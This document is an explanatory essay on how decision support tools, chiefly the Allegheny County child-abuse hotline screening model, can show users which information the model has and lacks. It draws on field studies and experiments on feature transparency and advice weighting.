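# Designing AI decision support tools that show what information the model has and lacks

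## What information a decision support model has and lacks

A decision support tool is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person making a decision. Doctors use these tools to estimate a patient's risk, judges use them before deciding whom to hold for trial, and social workers use them to choose which families to visit. The person usually still makes the decision, with the tool's output as one source of information among several. Organisations that install these tools often hope the user will supply what the software lacks.

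Users of a decision support tool need some grasp of the model's informational scope, meaning the information it does and does not have when it produces an output. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) write in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that many users, including child protection hotline workers, have a poor grasp of it.

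Workers at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each case, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Allegheny County (2024) reports that its screeners used no assessment tool before the current one. Many other places use checklists that workers fill in by hand, but the county objects that workers make mistakes on them and that a list short enough to complete during a shift may leave out relevant factors. The county instead adopted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on administrative records. According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), screeners began using Version 1 in August 2016, and Version 2 introduced a new algorithm and new data sources in December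 2018. The details below concern Version 1, which researchers have described most fully.

### Outcomes, features and unobservables

A predictive model estimates an outcome (Y) from features, or inputs (X), which are pieces of information about a case. Developers fit the model to many past cases with recorded X and Y. The fitting procedure finds the combination of features that best predicts Y in those cases, and the model applies that combination to the values of X in each new case.

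*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the hotline's tool, which contains two models. One estimates the probability that the child will be placed outside the home after an investigation, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call the hotline about the child again. The features cover demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health, for everyone involved in the referral. The developers fitted both models to referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. The software converts each probability to a whole number from 1 to 20, where each number represents a twentieth of the ranked cases, and shows the worker the highest number that either model gives to any child on the referral. A 20 therefore means that a child is in the riskiest twentieth, not that harm is nearly certain.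 If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the case out.

The model's inputs, X, do not include the call itself. If a neighbour calls to say that a toddler has been alone in the next apartment since the previous evening, the worker hears the report and how sure the neighbour sounds, and can ask questions. The model has only the family's records. Features that affect the outcome but are not available to the model are called unobservables, which Holstein and colleagues write as Z. The name can mislead, because these features are unobservable only to the model, and a person may be able to observe them.

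The worker does not know some of Z either, such as what the caller chose to leave out or what will happen in the apartment next week. The part of Z that the human decision-maker can see or knows is called private information. The neighbour's account is private in this sense because the worker has it and the model does not, whether or not it is confidential.

Hotline workers can open the same administrative records that feed the model, so in principle the model has no information they can't get. In practice, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, those records run to hundreds of data elements, and no worker can go through them systematically while deciding on a call. The model can process them all, which adds to what workers know from outside the records.

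When a model lacks a feature, its prediction is an average over that feature's possible values. The model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the records. The worker wants P(Y | X, Z), the probability given the records and the call. P(Y | X) is the average of P(Y | X, Z) over the calls that come in about families with the same records.

In an invented example, a hundred families have identical records and 30 of their cases end in a placement, so a well-fitted model based on those records gives each family a probability of 30 percent. In 20 of the cases, the caller reports a small child left alone overnight, and 16 of those (80 percent) end in a placement. In the other 80, the caller reports nothing like this, and 14 (17.5 percent) end in a placement. The 30 percent estimate is correct for the hundred families overall, but too low for the first group and too high for the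 second. A better fitting procedure would not correct this, because nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups.

Unobservables can also distort how the model is fitted. The county learns what an investigation would have found only if a worker who had heard the call decided to investigate. Workers therefore selected the past cases with known results partly on information that the records lack. Holstein and colleagues note that the standard statistical corrections for such a sample rule out this situation by assuming that humans had no relevant information that the model lacked.

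### Three kinds of gap

The content of the neighbour's call, like that of every other call, was never an input to the model. This kind of gap comes from the model's design, so it is the same in every case. Some of the missing information is hard to record. Holstein and colleagues observe that people often cannot put what they perceive into structured data without losing the context that made it useful. A worker's impression of a caller's fear is one example. Other information would fit easily in a table, but the developers never linked the database that holds it. In both cases, a designer who knows the model's input features can describe the gap once, in advance, for all users.

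A model can also lack accurate information about a single case, because the value of a feature it uses is blank, wrong or out of date. This was a serious problem with the Allegheny tool. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that certain database queries were returning zeros in error. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the values the software had used in real time with values recalculated later, and found mismatches across many features. The faulty queries explain some of the mismatches. Cases also change as they develop. For instance, the adult recorded as the perpetrator on the day of the call may differ from the one recorded later. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

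Missing data is harder to detect when the field holds a zero than when it is empty. A zero in the field for earlier referrals looks the same as the record of a family that nobody has ever reported, so the model lowers its risk estimate. A general notice that the tool uses child welfare history would have been true throughout the fault, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it in an affected case. Disclosing this kind of gap requires checking each case as it comes in. The Allegheny tool already disclosed some gaps in a crude way by displaying a score only when it had sufficient information, and 7.5 percent of referrals in the period received no score.

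Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have different gaps. A language model produces text from patterns in its training data, which ends at some date, and from whatever documents or messages the user or the surrounding software supplies. The Allegheny tool is not a language model, but if a county gave one the family's case file and asked it for advice on the call, the model would lack last night's police report unless someone had added it to the file. It might also lack a change in state law made after its training data ended. If the file were long, the software might pass on only part of it, leaving out documents the model needed.

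Someone can list all the hotline tool's features on a page, and the model has no other information. A language model has no such list, since its inputs differ between requests and users can rarely inspect its training data. Users may therefore not be able to tell whether the model ever had a given fact. It can also write a fluent paragraph about the family whether or not it had that fact, whereas a conventional model can be set to return nothing when a field is empty.

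### How disclosing scope differs from explaining, reporting confidence and reporting accuracy

Designers already give users several kinds of information about a model, and it is easy to assume that one of them covers informational scope.

An explanation, in the technical sense, describes how the model got from its inputs to its output. At the hotline, an explanation might be "The score is high mainly because of four earlier referrals." The worker learns from this that earlier referrals are an input, but an explanation can only include information in X. If it doesn't mention the toddler, the worker cannot tell whether the model gave that fact little weight or never had it. Holstein and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely on a model's output even when it contained large errors that they might otherwise have noticed.

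The Allegheny tool showed only the score, without an explanation or any feature values. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two ways in which showing them might have changed the effect of the false zeros. Workers might have noticed a zero that contradicted what they knew about the family. Or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, in which case they would have missed more children at risk. The data don't show which would have happened, because the county never tried displaying this information.

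Confidence is how certain a particular output is, expressed for example as a probability or a range around it. The software computes it from the features and the training data, so it has the same limits they do. In the invented example above, if the model had learned from a million families with identical records instead of a hundred, it could report 30 percent with a very narrow range and be just as wrong about the family next door to the caller. Low confidence is a reason for a worker to be careful, but it doesn't show the worker where to look.

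Accuracy summarizes a model's performance over many past cases, for example as the share of predictions that were right. It helps a county decide whether to buy a tool and a worker decide how far to rely on it in general. A worker handling a single call needs information about that particular case, because a model that is right 80 percent of the time may be wrong nearly every time a caller has just reported something decisive. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the model lacks useful information, since some outcomes are close to unpredictable for anyone.

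Disclosing scope supplies what these leave out, but it has an obvious weakness. A worker who reads "This score does not take the call into account" learns where to look, but not how much the call should change their judgment or in which direction.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared predictions that experts made by judgment with predictions from simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every comparison he could find, but he allowed for an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. If a formula predicts with high probability that a man will go to the movies this week, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg, a sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction.

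The formula has no term for broken legs because they are rare. A sample of ordinary size may not contain one, and a fitting procedure cannot estimate the effect of something that never occurs in its data. A person can predict the effect without a sample, from the general knowledge that a broken leg makes it hard to go to the cinema. The broken leg is private information, which the human has and the model lacks, and it is especially useful because it is enough by itself to determine the prediction. A hotline worker would have the same kind of information if the caller mentioned that the one violent adult in a family's records had died.

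Meehl warned that people are too quick to think they have found a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overruling the formula. He later wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula do so wrongly more often than rightly. This is an easy mistake to make because the special fact has to be strong evidence. When both kinds of error in a yes-or-no prediction are equally bad, overruling the formula helps only in cases where it is wrong more than half the time. If the formula is right in 80 percent of all cases, the special fact has to raise the chance of error from 20 percent to over 50. A death in the family may do that, but a caller's odd tone probably does not. At a hotline, missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, so a worker should need less evidence to overrule a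 low score than a high one. People can also make the opposite mistake of giving the model the same weight in every case, which is called naive advice weighting.

The false zeros in Allegheny County offer a partial test of the warning, and the workers did rather well. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15. Workers screened in almost 60 percent of the cases whose scores the fault had lowered, and around 30 percent of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. The pattern was weaker where the fault had overstated the risk. Workers screened in 66 percent of all cases labeled "mandatory" and 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake.

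This is rare evidence from real decisions by trained staff, but it only partly addresses Meehl's worry. The workers could still see the correct history in the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. They may have noticed the understated cases by looking up the information the model should have had, by listening to the call, or both. The study cannot separate these explanations, and only noticing the cases from the call would show that people can tell a real broken leg from an imagined one.

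## What users believe the model can see

Hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for many of the false zeros, which might suggest that they knew what information the model had and lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores on the screen. Among families who should have had the "mandatory screen-in" label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score the software displayed, even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points. The workers had not ignored the tool, either. After the launch, the overall share of cases they screened in stayed at around 45 percent, but the share among families with a correct placement score of 18 or more rose from 58 to 71 percent.

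Workers could have done all this without knowing any of the model's inputs. Someone who listens to the caller, reads the file and forms a view of the family will probably disagree with an inaccurate score more often than with an accurate one, whatever they believe about how the software produced it. Knowing the inputs matters more for deciding how far to move from the score, because a worker who has just heard something alarming needs to know whether the score already reflects it.

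### What hotline workers knew about their tool

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny hotline observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, who make the final decision on each case. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. Although the county had been using the tool for about five years by then, most of the 13 workers knew very little about how it worked or what data it used. One screener asked the interviewer which features went into the score, and another compared relying on it to religious faith.

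The county deliberately told its workers little about the model, although it publishes documentation on the web. The tool's designers and administrators worried that people who knew the inputs would enter data to get the score they wanted. Workers remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled being told which features the model used or how much each one counted.

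Screeners experimented with the tool. They bet with each other on the score before running it. They ran it with a particular relative on the referral, ran it again without that person, and compared the results. They also talked over surprising scores with colleagues in the open office. Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the county's published description of the model and found that workers had much of it right, though some beliefs were wrong or out of date.

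| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The broad category of the allegation had been an input since 2018 |
| Contact with public services raises the score, including welfare benefits | Criminal justice and behavioural health records were inputs, though a record of some disorders slightly lowered the score. Welfare records had not been an input since November 2018 |
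| More people on the referral raise the score | More parents, perpetrators and victims did, but more children lowered it |

At workers' request, the county added the allegation to the model in 2018, using a field in which workers choose a category such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse". Some workers still thought the allegation made no difference to the score. One screener told the researchers so, then reran an existing truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and saw the score go up. A worker with this belief may count the allegation twice, once in the score and again when adjusting it. But a worker who hears that the model "uses the allegation" could make the opposite mistake and assume that the score reflects the details of the call. The category leaves out almost all of them, so the neighbour's account of the toddler alone overnight would enter the model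 as little more than "Neglect".

The county's worry that workers would manipulate the score had some basis. One worker, who correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, described holding back when entering allegations that might raise it unfairly. But this happened even though the county had told workers little about the tool. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that withholding information prevented manipulation, and they found that it left workers distrustful of the tool and ill-equipped to use it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data and had no way to find out why.

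Workers had better grounds for their beliefs about what the model missed in individual cases. In one case, they overrode a high score because it seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative, and nothing in the model's data showed that the relative was there. Workers also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other, which raises the referral count. These observations support De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that workers had been checking scores against other information, though interviews cannot show how often such overrides were right.

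Some complaints that seemed to be about missing information were disagreements about how much a feature should count. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a companion study of the same hotline, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the family's situation today. If the worker knows that the father has since held a steady job and looked after his children, the worker has private information that the model lacks. If the worker thinks old prison terms shouldn't count, the model has the relevant fact and the dispute is over its weight, which the developers estimated from past cases. Naming the missing inputs helps only in the first case.

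A worker who correctly spots a gap in the model's information may still not act on it. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they had followed high scores against their own judgment because an internal analytics team held monthly meetings on how often workers overrode the mandatory label. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but during the observations they switched a case from "screen out" to "screen in" after seeing a high score that was still below the mandatory threshold. Workers' own accounts of how much they rely on the tool may therefore be unreliable.

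### What the workers asked for

Workers wanted to know which databases fed the model, which features it used, how much each feature counted, and which people on a referral had affected the score. One wondered whether dead relatives could raise the score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, developed ten ideas for changing the tool, sketched seven, and discussed them with 12 of the same 13 workers. The interviews took place during shifts, so no single idea was discussed with all 12.

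One sketch listed factors that had influenced the score next to factors the tool could not take into account. Six of the eight workers who saw it found it helpful. A supervisor expected to use it to check whether the main factors mattered in a given case, and to better justify an override if they didn't. A screener hoped it would help identify current safety concerns that were missing. Another screener wanted it to show only unusual factors, since workers have already gathered the usual ones by the time they run the tool.

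Several workers wanted to know which inputs the model used and how much weight it gave each one. One supervisor asked how much a family's public assistance counted compared with an income above $100,000. A list of inputs would have answered part of this question, because the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018. It would not have shown whether other features, such as contact with the courts, were acting as proxies for poverty.

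When the worker and the score disagreed, a second sketch instead pointed out factors the model had used and the worker might have overlooked. Six of the seven workers who saw it found it at least somewhat helpful, but all seven said its value would depend on the detail. In the sketch's example, the factor was that this was the mother's fourth referral. A screener wanted to know what was in the reports, since all four could be about the same incident, or come from neighbours who were tired of her children playing outside. The model had the number of reports but not this context, so naming the factor mainly showed the screener where to look next.

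All eight workers who discussed being able to add or remove information and see the new score expected it to help. They wanted to exclude relatives who had died or were no longer in the child's life, whom office rules required them to enter. They also suggested ways to prevent misuse, such as showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, or requiring a written reason for each change. However, the developers fitted the model to referrals that workers had entered under the usual rules, so it may not be as accurate on records that a worker has edited.

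The researchers also tried two ways of showing uncertainty. Workers had mixed responses to a probability curve drawn over the score. One screener thought a case would fall towards the lower end of the range if its earlier reports were unfounded, and towards the upper end if they were better founded. Another expected the curve to be confusing. Workers responded better to a sketch that flagged a case as unusual and gave reasons, such as "no perpetrator listed". It reminded one screener of a child with serious behavioural health diagnoses who had been treated in another county. The treatment records were missing, the score came out low, and the workers had to screen the case in anyway. A general list of inputs would have misled them here, because it would have included behavioural health.

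Not everyone wanted such warnings. One supervisor pointed out that anyone reading the referral can already see that it names no perpetrator. But a worker may have no reason to suspect that a missing record from another county exists. Warnings are therefore most useful for gaps the worker would not otherwise notice, though software cannot always detect those gaps either.

These findings show what experienced users want, which may not be what helps them. The workers reacted to drawings and made no real decisions with them. A list of missing factors could improve workers' judgment, but it could also give them a respectable reason for overrides they would have made anyway. Some workers valued the designs partly as a way to justify disagreement to others. The controlled experiments on disclosure described later can measure the effect on decisions.

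Users' limited time also restricts how much a display can show. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 child welfare screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county whose model uses 461 features. Teams there spend five to ten minutes on a case, most of it reviewing the details, and decide after a minute or two of discussion. They could not read 461 entries in that time, so a display has to leave most of them out. The researchers built five interfaces and recommend the one that shows how much individual factors contributed to a particular score. That interface is an explanation in the sense described earlier, so it covers only the information the model had.

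People without professional training also have trouble understanding what the inputs are. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, asked 15 people to explore a tool that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. The tool showed a sample patient's medical history, laboratory results and genetic information, along with the main factors behind the estimate and a page on the model's limitations. Users could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status and see how the estimate changed. They often understood the interface better than they thought, but limited explanation of the inputs, unclear terms and ambiguous statements of risk were still barriers.

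The screen already named the inputs, but this was not enough to prevent confusion. A label such as "polygenic risk score", which summarises the effects of many genetic variants, does not tell most people what the input covers. They would struggle to work out whether a parent's diabetes was extra information or something the score partly reflected. The study was small, and the researchers recruited classmates, lab-mates and relatives, with an average age of 28, who imagined that the sample patient's results were their own. The study can therefore identify sources of confusion but not how common they are among patients.

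### A trial in which workers knew the inputs

The best evidence that workers can combine a score with information from outside the model comes from a randomized trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). The trial took place at a child protection agency where teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The model used past child welfare records that the teams could already open. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and involved about 170 workers. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they had the option.

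Grimon and Mills then linked the cases to statewide hospital records. Children in the group with access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. A broader index of harm, which included established signs of abuse and neglect, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of families investigated did not change, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Hospital data are a valuable check because the agency's decisions do not directly produce them, as they do foster care placements.

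Investigations increased for children who later came to harm but not for children with high scores, so the teams did not get this result by following the score. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model predicted how much risk a child faced, while the workers also considered whether another visit would help. A family with a long history may have a high score but already be receiving all the help the agency can give.

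Grimon and Mills used software that compares the meaning of sentences to analyze the notes teams typed during their discussions. They found that access to the score changed what teams discussed. Teams appear to have paid more attention to matters that complemented the model's features, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The benefits were concentrated in complex referrals, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams some of the effort of searching through the family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. This is plausible but not certain, since the notes contain only what someone chose to write down, which may not be what decided the case.

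This happened without an on-screen prompt naming what the model lacked. Grimon and Mills attribute part of the success to the workers' clear understanding of the model's inputs, which the Allegheny workers did not have. It is easy to explain in a sentence that a model is built on past child welfare records, and a team that knows this can infer that the new allegation is its own responsibility. But the trial cannot show how much this knowledge contributed, because it varied access to the score, and no group received the score without knowing what went into it. Group discussion may also have mattered.

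### Teaching scope in training

If workers can learn the inputs beforehand, the screen may not need to repeat them. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) examines training as a way to teach people to weigh a model's predictions against human knowledge. Earlier research on training usually judged whether people relied on a model appropriately by comparing each decision with a known right answer. *Training Towards Critical Use* objects that fields such as social work, criminal justice and healthcare often have no recorded answer that matches both what the model predicts and what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

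The later version of the Allegheny tool predicts removal from the home within two years, while workers mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. Kawakami and colleagues asked five workers about this in the design interviews, and all five agreed that the two kinds of risk were different. Sending an investigator to a child in danger this week may be the right decision even if the child never enters foster care. A course that rewarded workers for matching the recorded outcome would teach them to count that decision as a mistake. A better course would teach them to ask what the score is based on, what they know beyond that, and whether the difference matters for the decision.

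Training suits gaps that come from a model's design, because these are the same on every call. Experienced call workers learn little from a notice that never changes, and it takes up space that could hold a warning about the current family. An instructor also has time to explain partial inputs, such as when the model has the category of the allegation but not the caller's account. Workers could practise on old cases, adding and removing facts to see how the score changes. The Allegheny workers taught themselves a good deal in much this way, but they did it on live referrals and nobody corrected their mistakes.

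New staff have the most to gain from practice at assessing a case before looking at the score, which could give them some of the experience that longer-serving colleagues gained before the tool was launched. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers who arrived after the launch would catch bad scores as well as those who had learned to read the raw records without the tool. By the time of the interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it.

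Training cannot cover everything, though. An instructor can warn that records from other counties may be missing, but cannot tell a worker whether they are missing for the child on today's referral. Lessons also go out of date. A screener who learned Version 1's inputs in 2016 would have been wrong about allegations and welfare records by the end of 2018. The risk of manipulation is no smaller when workers learn the inputs in a classroom. A worker who understands a gap may also still follow the score if managers discourage overrides.

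Training also depends on an employer who can require it and repeat it when the model changes. Someone who uses a diabetes calculator once at home has only the information on the screen to go on.

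## Telling users which inputs the model uses

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) argues for giving users a sentence that names the model's inputs. The makers of a home diabetes calculator cannot train its users, but they can put such a sentence on the screen.

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue for feature transparency, which means telling users which inputs the model uses without explaining how it combines them. They reason that designers cannot know a user's private information. One hotline worker may have just heard a frightened neighbour, while another has recognised a father who reports his ex-wife every month, and nobody could write a notice in advance that named both facts. But designers do know the model's inputs, because they chose them. If they list the inputs, each user can compare the list with what they know about the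 case and work out what the model is missing.

A list of the model's inputs takes little work to write, and it stays true for every user until the developers change the inputs. It also works for a black box (a model whose calculations users cannot see or follow), because users can notice that a fact is missing from the inputs without knowing the calculations. The list can help even with facts that no designer would have anticipated, such as the death of the only violent adult in a family's records. If the list includes no death records, a worker who hears of the death knows that the score does not reflect it.

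The study appeared in a special issue of *Management Science*. The editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* presents it as an explanation of why predictions often get worse when people override an algorithm, even though people sometimes have valuable information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how people combine the algorithm's prediction with their own.

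### Naive advice weighting

Suppose a person makes their own estimate, sees the model's prediction and settles on a number somewhere between the two. Their final answer is then a weighted average:

final estimate = w × model's prediction + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight a person gives the algorithm, w, is 0 if they ignore the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. Naive advice weighting means using the same w in every case, whether or not the person has useful private information.

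Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this with a task in which people predicted the demand for products. Each product had two numerical features, A and B, and the researchers set the true demand with an equation:

true demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B

The algorithm predicted 131 + 1.6A. It had the right coefficient for A but no access to B, which only the participants knew.

For a product with A = 50 and B = 120, the model predicts 211, but the true demand is 301 because B adds 90. A hypothetical user first guesses 260, then sees the model's prediction and averages the two, giving 235.5. The user's estimate was 41 units too low before seeing the prediction and is 65.5 units too low afterward.

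Another product has A = 50 and B = 4. The model again predicts 211, which this time is close to the true demand of 214. The same user first guesses 240 (also an invented figure) and again averages the guess with the prediction, which gives 225.5. This is closer to the true demand than the first guess, but accepting the model's prediction would have been better still.

With a constant weight of one half, the user relied on the model too much for the first product and too little for the second. A different constant weight would not solve the problem. If the user moved only a fifth of the way toward the model, the error would fall from 65.5 to 50.8 on the first product but rise from 11.5 to 20.2 on the second. Moving four fifths of the way would have the opposite effect. Persuading users to trust the tool more, or less, in general would therefore improve some of their predictions and worsen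 others.

The first product also shows that no method of weighting advice can always produce the correct answer. The correct answer, 301, lies outside the range between the model's 211 and the user's 260, so no weight from 0 to 1 can reach it. The user would have to adjust their first guess away from the model's prediction. The correct answer falls outside the range whenever the user and the model err in the same direction. If users guess too high as often as too low, this happens for half of all products, though it matters little when B is small and the model is nearly right.

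A little algebra separates the two sources of error. Let e be the error in the user's first guess. In this task, the error in the final estimate is

(1 − w) × e − w × 0.75B

The user keeps a share (1 − w) of their own error and takes on a share w of the model's omission. So w should be low when B is large, because the omission matters more, and high when B is small, because most of the risk then comes from the user's own error.

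For a user whose guesses are right on average but have a standard deviation of 30 units, the weight on the model's prediction that minimises the average squared error is 900 / (900 + (0.75B)²). This is 0.99 when B is 4 and 0.10 when B is 120. Equal weights are best only when B is about 40. But anyone who could choose weights this precisely would already know what B was worth, and could add that amount to the model's prediction instead.

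### Why people might split the difference

Averaging two people's estimates usually gives a good answer when both have the same information. If they can see a jar of beans equally well, for example, the errors in their guesses will partly cancel. Averaging fails when one of them knows a decisive fact that the other doesn't. In Meehl's broken leg example, a formula gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, while a friend who has seen his plaster cast gives him 2 percent. The average of 46 percent makes no sense as a forecast, because the friend already knows everything relevant.

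Not knowing the model's inputs gives people a further reason to compromise. The user who guessed 260 and then sees 211 cannot tell whether the model missed the effect of B, or whether it included B and the user misjudged the product.

Suppose a careful user knows that B is worth 90 units for this product but thinks there is an even chance that the model has already counted it. The user's best estimate is 211 plus half of 90, or 256. This is too low, but reasonable given the uncertainty. If told that the model has no access to B, the user would add the full 90 and reach 301. A sentence about the inputs can therefore improve the user's estimate considerably without revealing anything about the model's calculations.

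On the second product, however, the invented user answered 225.5 because they averaged in their own mistaken guess. Not knowing the inputs does not explain this error. B is worth only 3 units there, so a careful user who was unsure of the inputs would add 1.5 to 211 and answer 212.5. Naming the inputs may help the invented user see that they have no reason to disagree, but it does not by itself stop them from averaging.

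Users can sometimes discover the inputs without being told. A user who saw the model predict 211 for two products with the same A but very different B could infer that it ignored B. The Allegheny screeners did something similar when they reran the tool with a relative removed. This approach takes time and suitable cases, though, and some of the screeners' conclusions were wrong.

### What the first two experiments found

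In the first experiment, 359 online participants (according to the study's 2022 preprint) predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people were biased toward naive advice weighting, meaning they stayed too close to the algorithm's predictions when their private information was valuable and strayed too far when it was not. The bias increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

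Participants were biased toward giving the algorithm a constant weight, meaning that they did not vary their reliance on it nearly enough. They may well have moved somewhat further from the algorithm when B was large. The harm from this bias also depends on how much the value of private information varies. If B had been 120 for every product, participants could have given the algorithm a constant weight close to zero with little harm. The bias is harmful when a decisive fact turns up in some cases but not in others, as is usual at a hotline.

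The second experiment, which had 521 participants according to the preprint, tested feature transparency. Telling people which features the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25 percent. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to people becoming better at judging how to deviate from the algorithm in each case. A general rise or fall in trust would instead have changed w by a similar amount for every product.

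The experiment also tested a description of the algorithm's training data, which brought no significant improvement. The comparison suggests that not all additional information about an algorithm makes people more careful. This is probably because only a list of inputs lets users check whether the model has a particular fact. Reading that a model was trained on thousands of past sales may affect a shopkeeper's general confidence in it, but the shopkeeper still cannot tell whether the model's inputs include tomorrow's street festival. However, the lack of a significant result does not prove that the description had no effect, and another description might do better. For example, one that named every column in the training data would amount to a list of the inputs.

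### Deviating only because of private information

Feature transparency tells people what information the algorithm has and leaves them to decide how to use this knowledge. In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an intervention that also steered participants away from averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's. In effect, participants were to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for private information the algorithm lacked, even if they disagreed about the effect of the information it had. This reduced prediction error by 34 percent.

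The figure is nine percentage points higher than the 25 percent in the second experiment, but the experiments were separate, so the difference does not measure exactly how much the new method adds to feature transparency. An improvement is still plausible, because the method addresses a source of error that a list of inputs does not.

To see how, divide the invented user's first guesses into parts. Suppose that for the first product the user thought that A pointed to a demand of 185 and that B added 75, which makes 260. For the second, the user thought that A pointed to 235 and that B added 5, which makes 240. Both products have the same A, so the user should have arrived at 211 each time. People often make this sort of inconsistent judgment when they estimate by feel. The user's judgments about B were much better. If the user adds only those to the model's prediction, the errors shrink:

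| | Product with B = 120 | Product with B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True demand | 301 | 214 |
| Model's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| User's first guess | 260 | 240 |
| Average of the two | 235.5 | 225.5 |
| Model's prediction plus user's adjustment for B | 286 | 216 |

The error falls from 65.5 to 15 on the first product and from 11.5 to 2 on the second. The adjustment keeps all of the user's knowledge about B, whereas averaging discards half of it. The adjustment also leaves out the user's errors about A, since the model has already handled A correctly.

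In an earlier study, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) took this idea further by changing the question that people answer. They considered systems in which an algorithm uses a person's judgment to make the final prediction. Such a system can ask the person for a complete forecast, or only for an adjustment based on their private information. Ibrahim and colleagues proved in a simple mathematical model that asking for the adjustment produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Their experiments with students and workers from an online labour platform supported this.

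The advantage disappears if the person is perfectly consistent. If someone always reads A = 50 as 185, software that also has A can learn to subtract the 185 from the complete forecast and recover the adjustment for B. It cannot do this if the person reads A = 50 as 185 one time and 235 the next.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the benefit of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random error in using the information the algorithm has, and shrinks with their random error in using their private information. The same trade-off applies to a user who works without such software. Averaging with the model halves all of the user's errors, including errors about B, while a direct adjustment passes on errors about B in full. In the demand task, suppose a user's errors about A and about B are independent and zero on average, with standard deviations a and b. Compared with splitting the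 difference, adding an adjustment gives a lower average squared error when

a² + (0.75B)² > 3b²

This condition holds easily when B is large or the user is erratic about A. It fails when B is small and the user reads far too much into it. Such a user resembles Meehl's clinicians, who too often thought they had found a special fact, like a patient's broken leg, that justified overriding the statistical prediction. Telling these users to adjust for private information would lead them to act fully on their worst judgments.

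Letting the software combine the judgments offers some protection because it can learn how far to trust a person's adjustments. If a manager's adjustments have typically been twice as large as they should be, the software can halve them. The special issue's introduction describes a related method by Flicker, which converts a manager's forecasts into a corrected range of possible demand and uses that range to set the stock level. In eight experiments, some of which gave people private information as images or sounds, the method did better than both people's own orders and the comparison algorithms. However, the person no longer makes the final decision. A shop may accept this for its stock levels, but the law or professional rules may not allow it when a judge decides whether to hold someone for trial.

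The form of the prediction also affects how easily users can adjust it. In the demand task, the prediction was in units sold, so users could state their adjustment in the same units. The Allegheny score only ranks families, so workers who believe that a call makes a case more serious have no natural way to decide whether to add two points or five. They can still use the method's rule about reasons, by asking whether they disagree with the score because they know something the model lacks or only because they read the same records differently.

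### What the list leaves to the user

Even a perfect list of inputs shows only that B is missing. Users have to know from other sources whether B raises or lowers demand, and by roughly how much. The estimate can be rough. In the demand task, adjusting for B brings the user closer to the truth than the model's prediction if the adjustment has the right sign and is less than twice the correct size. For the first product, adding anything between 0 and 180 units would be an improvement. Adding exactly 180 would give 391, which is 90 too high and as wrong as making no adjustment.

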